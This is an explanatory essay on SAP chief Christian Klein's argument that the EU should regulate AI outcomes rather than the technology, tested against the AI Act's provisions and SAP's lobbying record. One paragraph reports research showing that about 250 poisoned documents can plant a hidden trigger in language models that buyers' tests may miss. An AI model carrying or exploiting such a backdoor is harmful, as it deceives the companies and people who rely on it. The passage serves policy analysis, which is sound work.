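# Christian Klein on the EU AI Act: regulate uses, not technology

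## What the AI Act regulates and how it affects SAP

Christian Klein, chief executive of the German software company SAP, argues that Europe should regulate the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on businesses and people, not the technology itself. SAP sells AI features to companies across Europe, so it has to comply with the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Much of the Act already regulates AI according to how it is used, but one part regulates the technology.

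Klein was born in 1980 and joined SAP as a student in 1999. According to SAP's *Christian Klein* profile, he joined the Executive Board in 2018, became co-chief executive with Jennifer Morgan on 11 October 2019, and has been sole chief executive since 20 April 2020. Bühler's *Christian Klein* dates Klein's earlier job as finance chief of SAP SuccessFactors, the group's personnel-software business, to 2011 and 2012. As a board member he oversaw SAP's supply-chain software and S/4HANA, its flagship product for finance and core operations. Together, these products and SuccessFactors hold invoices, orders, stock records, job applications and staff reviews. The Act treats an AI feature that works on invoices very differently from one that works on job applications, even if both run on the same model.

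### The layers of the Act

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* describes it as essentially product safety legislation: companies must make AI systems safe before selling them, and the duties grow with the risk. Most duties fall on providers or deployers, as defined in Article 3. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. When SAP sells an AI system, it is typically the provider and its customer is the deployer, but SAP is also a deployer when it uses AI internally.

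Article 5 bans some practices outright (eight in the original text), including social scoring, building facial-recognition databases by untargeted scraping, and manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans selling or using AI systems to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, which directly affects personnel software. Outside workplaces and schools, the same software is subject to disclosure and other duties instead, so the ban depends on how the software is used.

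High-risk systems matter most to SAP, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two ways a system can be high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the safety laws in Annex I (machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, among others) and those laws require an outside body to assess that product. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the annex's eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Employment includes recruitment tools that "analyse and filter job applications".

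Classification therefore depends on a system's "intended purpose", the Act's term for the use its provider intends. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements are evidence of that purpose, so SAP's brochures help determine which rules its products face. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasoning and register the system. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which in EU data protection law means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone.

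The transparency duties in Article 50 are harder to classify as rules purely about use or purely about technology. They depend on what a system does, such as conversing or generating content, whatever the business reason for it. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. The same chatbot duty applies whether the system answers payroll questions or takes shoe orders.

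Chapter V regulates the technology most directly. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no such chapter. Legislators added it after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and negotiators disagreed over the rules for these models, then called foundation models. As a rough test, the Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video.

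Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the previous threshold, is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". It is therefore classed as posing systemic risk, which brings further duties. The maker must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject that argument, designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or impact, or amend the threshold as the technology changes. The Commission explains in a separate Q&A that it wants to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies develop.

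None of this depends on what a customer does with the model, so Klein's description of a law that regulates technology fits here. But the Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and its foreseeable effects on health, safety and fundamental rights. Legislators used computing power as a stand-in for potential harm because a regulator can check it before any harm occurs.

A system outside all these layers faces no new requirements, as Smuha notes, except Article 4's general duty to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough.

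### Duties, fines and the original calendar

The provider of a high-risk system has the longest list of duties:

- **Risk (Article 9):** manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system before sale against metrics chosen in advance.
- **Data (Article 10):** use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias.
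- **Records (Articles 11, 12, 18 and 19):** write technical documentation before sale and keep it for ten years; build in automatic logs and keep those under the provider's control for at least six months.
- **Instructions (Article 13):** give deployers the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.
- **Oversight and robustness (Articles 14 and 15):** design the system so that a person can override or stop it, and make it accurate and secure.
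- **Market access (Articles 16, 17 and 43 to 49):** run a quality management system, complete a conformity assessment to demonstrate that the system meets these requirements, sign a declaration to that effect, affix the CE mark and, for most Annex III systems, register in an EU database.

Most of this work comes before the first sale. Afterwards, the provider must monitor the system, report serious incidents, and correct, withdraw or recall it if it does not comply.

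Legislators staggered the start of the rules and set separate ceilings for fines:

| Layer | Start date as enacted | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| General-purpose models (Chapter V) | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
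| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) later moved the two high-risk dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

Large companies face the higher of the two amounts, and small and medium-sized ones the lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million for breaching its high-risk duties, twenty times the fixed sum. Misleading an authority carries a separate ceiling of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. These are maximums, and regulators must set each fine by weighing, among other things, how many people the breach affected and how much damage they suffered. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement action under Article 5.

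Under Article 111, a high-risk system on the market before 2 August 2026 came under the rules only if its design changed significantly after that date. A vendor that updates its software continually cannot count on this exemption for long. Systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 even without such changes. Makers of general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply.

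### A feature that ranks job applicants

Suppose SAP adds a feature to its personnel software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. SAP builds the feature on another company's general-purpose model, and a manufacturer uses it to fill vacancies.

The feature is high-risk because filtering job applications is a purpose listed in Annex III. SAP could hardly invoke the exception in Article 6(3), since scoring candidates on their personal data is profiling. Leaving the final choice to a recruiter would not help either. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that under the Commission's draft a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a human makes the decision. Addleshaw Goddard also read the draft to mean that human oversight is a duty for high-risk systems and does not take a system out of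 that category.

Under Article 53, the model maker's main duties are to document how it trained and tested the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, publish a summary of the training content, and give SAP enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet SAP's own obligations. If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the maker to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), take measures against systemic risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The hiring feature adds an obligation under Article 25(4), which requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help it will give.

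As the provider, SAP has all the duties that apply to high-risk systems. It would have to test whether the ranking disadvantages particular groups, tell customers how accurate the ranking is, and design the screen so that recruiters can see why a candidate ranks low and can set the ranking aside. The Act requires a design that helps users stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Data governance is harder because SAP did not assemble the data behind the model and depends on the maker's documentation and the contract between them for much of what it needs to know.

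The manufacturer has fewer duties, mostly under Article 26. It must follow SAP's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to overrule the system, and make sure that any data it enters suit the system's purpose. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform SAP and the authorities. Applicants have a right to know that the system is part of the process. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can also demand that the manufacturer, not SAP, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike a private manufacturer, a city government would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use (Article 27) and register its use of the system.

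If SAP uses the same model for a feature that only summarises invoices, the model maker keeps all its Chapter V duties, including those triggered by the 10^25 threshold, but no longer needs the Article 25(4) agreement. SAP and the manufacturer lose almost all their duties. Summarising invoices is not an Annex III purpose, so SAP needs no conformity assessment, CE mark or registration. Nor must it document why the feature is not high-risk, because that duty applies only to systems covered by Annex III. The manufacturer owes no notices or explanations under the high-risk rules. Both must still train their staff under Article 4, and data protection law still applies to any personal data on the invoices. SAP may also have to mark the summaries as machine-generated under Article 50. That article exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning, but whether a summary qualifies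 is open to argument.

The classification can change again after the sale. If the manufacturer adapted the invoice tool to sort job applications, Article 25 would make the manufacturer the provider of a high-risk system, with the same duties SAP would have had for the ranking feature. SAP would no longer count as its provider, but would have to cooperate and supply information unless it had clearly specified beforehand that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system.

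## 2023 to September 2024: Klein's statements as the Act was negotiated and passed

Klein made his best-known argument about AI rules in October 2024, two months after the Act came into force. He said, in remarks carried by NBC DFW, that Europe should focus on the results of AI and avoid regulating the technology. In 2023, while legislators were still arguing over the Act's contents, he spoke in public about AI mainly as a source of growth for SAP. There is no known statement by Klein on the Act from that year, in English or German, so there is no evidence that he already held his later view. The German, French and Italian governments, however, were making the same argument by November 2023.

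### Growth, data protection and responsible AI

In May 2023, SAP (2023) quoted Klein as saying that customers turned to the company partly because of "new regulations", geopolitical tensions, and shortages of products and skills. He meant regulation in general, which was partly good for SAP as a seller of business software.

The German business daily Handelsblatt published an interview with Klein on 28 June. In Sychev's summary for the news agency Reuters, Klein said that SAP addressed a $500 billion market and that generative AI would enlarge it considerably. He called the technology "a huge growth driver". As an example, he said he expected personnel software to configure itself and automate steps of the work. SAP had announced in mid-May that it would work more closely with Microsoft on generative AI for recruiting. The Act classifies recruiting tools that filter or rank applicants as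 high-risk. The summary does not mention regulation, but it is only a few sentences long, and Klein may have said more in the full interview.

A month later he told Axios' *Human intelligence* that SAP planned to charge customers who used its AI features 30% more on average, and that he expected AI to double the company's addressable market to $1 trillion by 2028. He also saw an advantage in SAP being German, because the country believes strongly in data protection and data sovereignty (control over where data are kept and who can reach them), which he said were especially relevant in the age of AI. The reporter paraphrased this favourable remark, which is the closest Klein is known to have come that year to discussing rules that affect AI. But a chief executive can welcome strict protection of personal data, which reassures customers who store their payrolls with SAP, and still oppose a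 separate law on AI.

On 21 November, apparently also in 2023, Klein spoke to students at the Technical University of Munich. He stressed the need for responsible and reliable AI, urged the students to use it for social good, particularly against climate change, and presented Joule, SAP's AI assistant. The university's short account of the evening mentions no legislation. "Responsible AI" can describe either what a company chooses to do or what a law should require, so the phrase does not show where he stood in the argument then under way in Brussels.

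### SAP's answer to the Australian government

SAP as a company was much more specific. Its Australian subsidiary sent a long written response to the Australian government's 2023 consultation on safe and responsible AI. The response mentions neither Klein nor the AI Act.

SAP asked Australia to build on existing laws "rather than using a technology-specific regulatory approach". It argued that AI's effects on workers have little in common with its effects on vehicle safety, so the regulators already responsible for each field should decide whether new rules are necessary. SAP said intervention should increase with the likelihood and severity of harm. A self-driving car would probably require some intervention, but a program that optimises a company's stock levels would not. SAP also wanted regulators to consider the benefits lost by not using a system, since an AI tool in healthcare might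 be worth the risk even if it processes very sensitive data.

Some of this resembles the AI Act, which also ties its duties to risk and separates the company that develops a system from the one that uses it. On other points, SAP wanted looser rules. It preferred Britain's approach at the time, in which sector regulators apply shared principles and a central body coordinates them. It advised against blanket bans on particular AI technologies, although its own ethics policy forbids staff to build systems for purposes such as manipulating people or re-identifying anonymised data. It opposed transparency duties across all sectors beyond planned changes to Australian privacy law. It thought a risk-based approach should help governments decide when to intervene, but should not be a requirement for companies. The AI Act took the opposite approach on bans, transparency and risk management.

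SAP based its submission on the principle that whoever is best placed to spot and limit a risk should answer for it. It said that it built its partners' foundation models into its products but did not operate large language models itself, and that it could not see or control how customers used its tools. It concluded that customers should be responsible for telling people when AI plays a part in an important decision, and that businesses should be largely free to divide duties between themselves by contract.

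Applied consistently, that principle would give a model's maker some duties whatever the eventual use, as well as pushing responsibility towards the customer. If a model has absorbed a bias from its training data, a manufacturer using SAP's software is poorly placed to find it, and so is SAP if it bought the model from someone else. The AI Act nearly failed that autumn over whether to impose such duties on model makers by law.

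### The dispute over foundation models

The European Parliament's negotiating position, adopted in June 2023, would have regulated foundation models directly. It defined them as models "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Providers would have duties before any customer had chosen a use for their models. According to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*, they would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and register their models in an EU database before release.

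Around 10 November, France and Germany asked to drop the proposed rules on foundation models, arguing that they would hurt European developers such as the French start-up Mistral. Parliament's negotiators reportedly walked out of the meeting early. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, said that when he left the room he would have given the Act at most a 10% chance. By the following week, he put its chances back at 50%.

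Germany, France and Italy then set out their alternative in a joint paper, which Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) quoted. They wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks lay in how people applied AI systems. Germany's Economy Ministry agreed. Volker Wissing, the minister for digital affairs, said, "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology". He thought Europe could not otherwise compete with the best in the world. At the government's digital summit in Jena, Robert Habeck, the economy minister, also opposed restrictions on the basic technology. Civil society representatives there called for strict legal rules, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Controversy at digital summit on AI*.

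German ministers were using the slogan before Klein is known to have said anything like it. Their version differed slightly because it referred to applications, while the word associated with Klein a year later was "results". A regulator can examine an application before a product goes on sale, but results may appear only afterwards. Wissing's sentence is compatible with every duty the Act places on a high-risk hiring tool.

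Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, explained that the three governments wanted the law to cover, for example, the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model that powered it. Model developers would instead be subject to "mandatory self-regulation", which meant following codes of conduct and publishing model cards that describe how a model works, its capabilities and its limits. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that penalties would follow only after systematic breaches and a study of their impact. A parliamentary official called the governments' paper "a declaration of war".

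Voss objected that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for others, which was what Parliament was asking for. Both sides accepted that a company building on a model needs information from the model's maker. They disagreed about what else the maker should have to do and whether anyone could punish it for failing. A company in SAP's position is better off with a model card that the maker must supply by law than with one it can neglect without penalty.

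Industry mostly backed the governments. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 17 November that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose a two-tier system for foundation models. In *AI Act KI Regulierung nicht KI Blockade werden*, the German digital association Bitkom asked legislators to keep the original risk-based approach and warned that treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk would drive developers out of the EU. DSAG, the German-speaking association of SAP users, took a milder position. Its technology chief said in E3 Magazine's *Commentary On Developments With EU AI Legislation* that the law should reduce the dangers of AI without burdening businesses or stifling innovation. Europe's creative industries sided against the governments, Meyer noted, largely because they wanted model makers to disclose where their training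 data came from.

SAP had money at stake as an investor in Aleph Alpha, a German model developer that the government in Berlin championed. Aleph Alpha feared excessive regulation of foundation models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* ERP Today's *SAP backs Aleph Alpha’s $500m series B round* lists Bosch and Schwarz Group, the German retailer whose use of AI Klein had praised to Axios, among the other backers. SAP also invested in the American developer Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere that year. These investments gave SAP a reason to prefer light rules for model makers, but as a buyer of models it also had a reason to want reliable documentation. There is no evidence that Klein intervened on behalf of either interest.

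The negotiators settled the rules for foundation models in the first 22 hours of their final session, which began on 6 December. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" over codes of conduct. The compromise was a two-tier system of the kind the industry federations had opposed. It set basic duties for the makers of all foundation models, with exceptions for open-source ones, and stricter duties for the most powerful. The Council's press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), could be read as describing either a law about uses or a law about technology. It still described the law's main idea as regulating AI by its capacity to harm society, but it listed rules for high-impact general-purpose models first among the new elements.

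### "We are not a Union"

The following month, Vanham and Gordon (2024) interviewed Klein at the World Economic Forum in Davos for *SAP CEO knew its cloud transformation would temporarily devastate its stock*. He complained that Europe had too many rule-makers. SAP had to build separate products for France, Germany and other markets, he said, and start-ups could not afford to. He wanted "a true digital union" and more power for the European level. In Germany, he wanted to change the constitution so that the states would hand some of their powers to a digital ministry. The country had a digital minister, Wissing, "but he doesn't have a lot to say", Klein said.

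Klein did not mention the AI Act, even when he listed uses of AI that it would cover. He said, for example, that "AI can make a preselection for HR in hiring". He presented this high-risk use only as proof that useful AI had arrived.

Parliament and the Council formally adopted the Act that spring. In June, at SAP's Sapphire conference in Barcelona, Klein again raised the problem of fragmentation. ITPro's *What differentiates SAP's generative AI from all the rest?* quoted him as saying, "The point is, we are not a Union." He said SAP could cope with the differences between countries, but start-ups needed a large market to grow quickly and attract capital, as their American and Chinese rivals had. He also wanted better conditions for collecting and sharing data, and gave public healthcare as an example.

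In the same appearance he presented Europe's demands on data as something SAP was good at meeting. He said the company was "super transparent" about its algorithms and how it stored data, and could keep the data in Europe. He also said that everyone had a right to understand what was happening to their data, and that this set SAP apart. The reporter, not Klein, observed that regulation in Europe was tight. But Klein's sales argument works better where customers face strict rules, since a buyer with legal duties has more reason to pay for a supplier that can explain its system.

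By August 2024, three weeks after the Act entered into force, Klein had developed his complaint into a set of policy priorities. When Vanham (2024) asked him in *How CEO Christian Klein spearheaded SAP’s seismic shift to a cloud company* what he would do as an economic policymaker, Klein named removing unnecessary barriers to data flows, unifying regulation, and climate change. He objected to 27 countries writing their own rules on matters such as cloud computing, and feared that the world's large economies would diverge in the same way. He said start-ups and medium-sized companies lacked the means to deal with such complexity. There is some tension between wanting data to cross borders freely and advertising storage in Europe, though a customer's choice of location is different from a legal barrier.

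The AI Act met part of what Klein was asking for in 2024. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state, so a provider does not start from 27 separate AI laws. SAP pressed for that benefit in June, asking in its German lobby register entry, Lobbyregister's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024), that no national duties be added to those in the Act. Enforcement was a weaker point, because much of it would fall to national authorities. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had warned during the talks that national enforcement alone would not be enough. Klein's criticism of fragmentation could therefore have led him to ask for a more centralised Act as easily as for a lighter one.

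### The AI Pact

Because most of the Act's duties would not apply for another year or more, the European Commission invited companies to prepare early by signing voluntary pledges, known as the AI Pact. It announced the first signatories, more than a hundred companies, on 25 September 2024. SAP is on the Commission's list of signatories, which has since grown to more than 230 names and does not include signing dates.

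According to the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), every signatory commits to at least three actions:

- adopt a strategy for governing AI that encourages its use in the organisation and works towards compliance with the Act;
- identify which of its AI systems the Act is likely to class as high-risk;
- promote knowledge of AI among staff and ensure ethical and responsible development.

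The second pledge involves the most work for a company with SAP's range of products. SAP would have to sort its features by intended purpose, separating, for instance, a tool that ranks applicants from one that summarises invoices. None of the three core pledges covers the duties of general-purpose model makers, so a company could sign them all and still think that the Act should not have regulated models. More than half of the first signatories also promised measures such as human oversight or the labelling of deepfakes. The pledges are not legally binding, and the Commission invited companies to report publicly on their progress after a year.

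## October 2024: the call to regulate outcomes, tested against the Act

Klein's earliest known public criticism of AI-specific rules came in a Financial Times interview during a visit to Silicon Valley, within a week of the Commission announcing the AI Pact's first signatories. Digi.no's *SAP-sjefen advarer EU mot overregulering av KI* (2024) summarised the interview on 1 October, and Thakur reproduced it in *SAP Chief warns EU against over-regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

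"I'm totally against regulating the technology," Klein said. He argued that Europe would lose competitiveness if he could test his AI models better in California. He said companies in Europe would also be at a "massive disadvantage" if the EU over-regulated the use of data for developing AI while the United States still allowed it. But he thought Europe was having "the right discussion" about how to regulate AI's impact on businesses and end users. His summary was "Don't regulate the technology. Regulate the outcome." Digi.no reported his approval of the European discussion, but a summary by the trade publication PYMNTS left it out and made him sound more hostile to Brussels than he was.

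PYMNTS dates Klein's interview with the broadcaster CNBC to 22 October. SAP had just reported a 9% rise in quarterly revenue, and its shares were at a record high. Klein asked how European start-ups could compete with those in China, elsewhere in Asia and the United States if Europe alone regulated the technology. In the version carried by NBC DFW, he also said that SAP's training of algorithms and the uses it builds into customers' businesses "need to deliver the right outcome for the employees, for the society".

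He went furthest in a podcast interview. Fortune published the transcript on 20 November as *A key lesson for leaders from SAP’s CEO* (2024). "I'm all in for regulations, but on the business side, the outcome," he said. He wanted to understand AI's impact on society, workers and customers. He also conceded that regulation was "not that punishing" for SAP, which had more staff in the United States than in Europe and a large lab in India. He said start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha could not spread their work across countries in this way.

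Klein did not use the phrase "high-risk" in any of the three interviews, nor did he name the AI Act or any of its provisions. The link to the Act came from the reporters. Taken together, his remarks amount to this argument, although he left the fourth premise unstated:

1. Europe regulates AI technology itself, including how companies train and test models and what data they use, or is about to do so.
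2. Competitors in the United States and China do not face the same rules.
3. The difference holds back European companies, above all start-ups, which need speed, data and a large market.
4. Rules about outcomes would protect workers, customers and society well enough without these costs.

He concluded that Europe should regulate outcomes and leave the technology alone.

### What "outcome" could mean

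Regulating outcomes could mean setting rules that depend on a system's use and apply before anyone sells it. Wissing, the German digital minister, had argued for such rules in 2023, and the Act's duties for hiring tools are an example. Klein's remarks to CNBC about uses and employees support this reading, as does his interest in the impact on end users. A regulator who wants to protect job applicants before a tool rejects any of them has to examine what the tool is for.

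Taken literally, though, regulating outcomes would mean making companies pay for harm that has already happened. There is little reason to think Klein meant this, because he did not mention courts or compensation in any of the interviews. The EU was, however, extending that kind of law at the time. On 10 October 2024, between the two October interviews, the Council adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination, so it would not help an applicant whom a biased tool had ranked last.

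Klein was clearer about what he opposed. He told Fortune that start-ups would face a "big blocking issue" if Europe regulated the technology itself "from day one", or how to train algorithms. Both start-ups he named had built general-purpose models. This is an objection to model-level rules, which are in Chapter V of the Act.

Klein's remarks therefore best support rules for uses and none for models, roughly what Germany, France and Italy had proposed a year earlier. It is unclear whether he would accept a rule that applies because of a system's use but dictates how a company builds it. Article 10's data standards, for instance, apply to a hiring tool because of its purpose, but they govern how its provider trains it. Klein may object to any rule on how to train algorithms, which would include Article 10, or he may only want a system's use to determine whether it faces such rules, in which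 case he could accept it.

### Testing and foreign competitors

Most of the Act's rules already depend on how a system is used, so the claim that Europe regulates the technology itself is true mainly of Chapter V. Klein's complaint about testing fits the Act even less, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The Act therefore leaves SAP as free to experiment in Walldorf as in California, with the small exception that the duty to notify the Commission about a model above the 10^25 threshold can arise before training ends.

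The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If SAP wanted to try its ranking tool on a manufacturer's actual applicants before completing the conformity assessment, Article 60 would require it to submit a test plan to the national authority for approval, register the test and obtain the applicants' informed consent. SAP would also have to finish within six months, or twelve with an extension, and make sure that people could reverse or disregard the tool's rankings. Klein has a point here, since a company running the same trial in most of the United States needs no such approval. But these conditions apply because the tool helps decide who gets a job, and they would not apply to a trial of the invoice tool.

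Article 2 of the Act covers any provider that sells an AI system or general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. It also covers providers and deployers based outside the EU if people use a system's output inside it. A Californian start-up that sells a hiring tool to a German manufacturer has the same duties as a start-up from Berlin, so the Act does not favour foreign companies within Europe. Thakur cites the Financial Times's observation that Meta and Apple had declined to launch some AI products in the region because of EU digital rules. The absence of these products leaves more room for European competitors, but it also deprives other companies of products they would have built on.

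Any handicap must therefore have another source. Some compliance costs are fixed. Technical documentation costs much the same to write whether a tool has ten customers or ten thousand, so a small company pays more per sale. Start-ups also depend on their home market. A Berlin start-up usually looks for its first customers in Europe and must comply from the first sale, whereas a Californian one can grow for years before deciding whether to sell there. Klein came close to this point when he told Fortune that young companies need "a market to scale". The Act offers small companies lower maximum fines, simplified documentation, and free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. These measures reduce the handicap but do not give a start-up a larger home market.

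### Training data

Klein's complaint about data concerns the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, more than the AI Act. Article 2(7) of the Act leaves it to the GDPR to govern whose personal data a company may use to train a model. Article 10(5) loosens the rules in one respect, by letting providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. The Act does add duties, such as the data standards for high-risk systems and the copyright policy that model makers must adopt. But recital 106 says the copyright duty should apply wherever the maker trained the model, so that nobody gains an advantage by training under laxer copyright rules abroad.

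The GDPR, by contrast, can create the disadvantage Klein described. It applies to data processing connected with a company's establishment in the EU, even if the servers and the people concerned are elsewhere. It covers a company without such an establishment mainly when the company offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The GDPR therefore normally applies if a German company trains a model on American customers' records, but normally does not if an American rival with no European operations trains on the same records.

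Even so, Klein did not ask for the GDPR's repeal. He told Fortune it was "well intended" but had "large gray zones", and that every data protection officer, who advises a company on the law and monitors its compliance, understood it differently. He said Germans in particular tended to choose the cautious interpretation, which stopped projects. A month later the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted an opinion on AI models. It accepted that developers can sometimes train on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. But this has to be judged case by case, so much of the uncertainty remained.

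BvD, the German professional association of data protection officers, disagrees with Klein about the cause. Its *Stellungnahme zum oeffentlichen Entwurf* (2025) argues that data protection loses its undeserved reputation as an obstacle to innovation if companies plan for it from the start. BvD represents the people Klein was criticising, so it has an interest in making this argument. But it too wants legislators to set clear prohibitions and powers, and wants regulators and courts to explain how the GDPR, the AI Act and other EU laws fit together. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) groups the AI Act with the GDPR, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Data Act. A developer in Europe may have to deal with several of these laws at once, even if models were exempt from the AI Act.

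### For and against rules on models

Klein's argument depends most on an unstated premise, that rules about outcomes would be enough. The main objection is that a company building on someone else's model cannot fully inspect or repair it. SAP can test whether its hiring tool disadvantages older applicants, and it can add instructions, filter the answers or change supplier. But it cannot examine the data from which the model learned the bias, and it cannot retrain the model without the maker's help unless the maker has released the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

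Some faults may not show up in SAP's tests. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes, including their largest, with 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment did not cover models as large as the leading commercial ones. But a buyer who did not know the trigger phrase could test such a model for weeks and find nothing wrong. The maker is much better placed to screen the training data, so under the principle in SAP's own Australian submission, that duty would fall to the maker.

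Some dangers also exist before anyone has chosen a business use for a model. A model may be able to help an intruder break into computer networks, and the intruder will not comply with requirements such as a conformity assessment. If the maker has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Prosecuting the intruder afterwards would be outcome-based regulation, but it would come too late to protect the victims. Klein spoke about effects on society, workers and customers, and his examples all came from ordinary business software. His argument is much stronger for that kind of software than for misuse of a powerful model.

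Defenders of Klein's position can reply that model-level rules also burden harmless uses. The maker of a general-purpose model will try to recover the cost of its Chapter V duties from all its customers, including those that only summarise invoices. If a small developer has only customers like these, the duties may add little safety. The criticism is fair, but the maker has to document a model only once. Without that documentation, every company building a high-risk tool on the model would have to find out the same facts separately, often with less access. The Act also reserves the costly duties, such as adversarial testing, for models with systemic risk.

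The other reply, that rules written around a technology age quickly, is more damaging to the Act. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which competed with leading American models. The company reported that the model used 37 billion parameters at a time and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common estimate of the computing power used in training is six times the product of these two numbers, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the threshold negotiators had agreed on a year earlier. The Commission has the power to correct for this, but using it would make it harder for developers to know in advance which rules they will face. The case is a good reason to doubt computing power as a measure of danger, but a much weaker reason to drop the maker's duty to document and test its model, because SAP would need that information however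 much computing power the training had taken.

### SAP's lobby-register entry

Less than four months after Klein told CNBC that Europe should not regulate the technology, SAP itself asked for requirements on model makers. Germany's lobby register, where companies declare what they want from the Bundestag and the federal government, keeps old versions of each entry. In June 2024, according to Lobbyregister, SAP wanted the government to add no national duties and to clarify how the Act fitted with the GDPR and the Data Act. The version of 21 January 2025, Lobbyregister's *SAP SE* (2025), linked the same wording to a draft German law implementing the Act. The version of 27 January, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), still opened with that wording.

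SAP rewrote the entry in early 2025, no later than 18 February. Lobbyregister's *SAP SE* (2025), the version from that day, calls for a risk-based approach and a sensible division of responsibilities between providers of AI systems, their users and the providers of foundation models. It also asks for "sensible requirements" for foundation-model providers and clear definitions of whom the rules cover. The earlier requests for clarity and for implementation without national additions remain. Lobbyregister's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026) shows that SAP kept this text when it linked the entry to a new draft law, and Lobbyregister's *SAP SE* (2026) still contains it in September 2026.

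SAP was much harsher about the Data Act. On 17 February 2025, Lobbyregister's *Data Act der Europäischen Union* (2025) listed the law's suspension, revision or abolition as SAP's aim. SAP dropped the word "abolition" the next day. SAP does not ask for the suspension or repeal of the AI Act, or of its rules for models, in any of these versions.

Klein and four other Executive Board members are among the 22 people listed as lobbying directly for SAP in February 2025, but the list does not show that he wrote the new text or argued for it. The text was also an odd request to German legislators, because Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V. SAP may have hoped that Germany would argue its case in Brussels, where experts were then drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models, but the entry does not mention the code.

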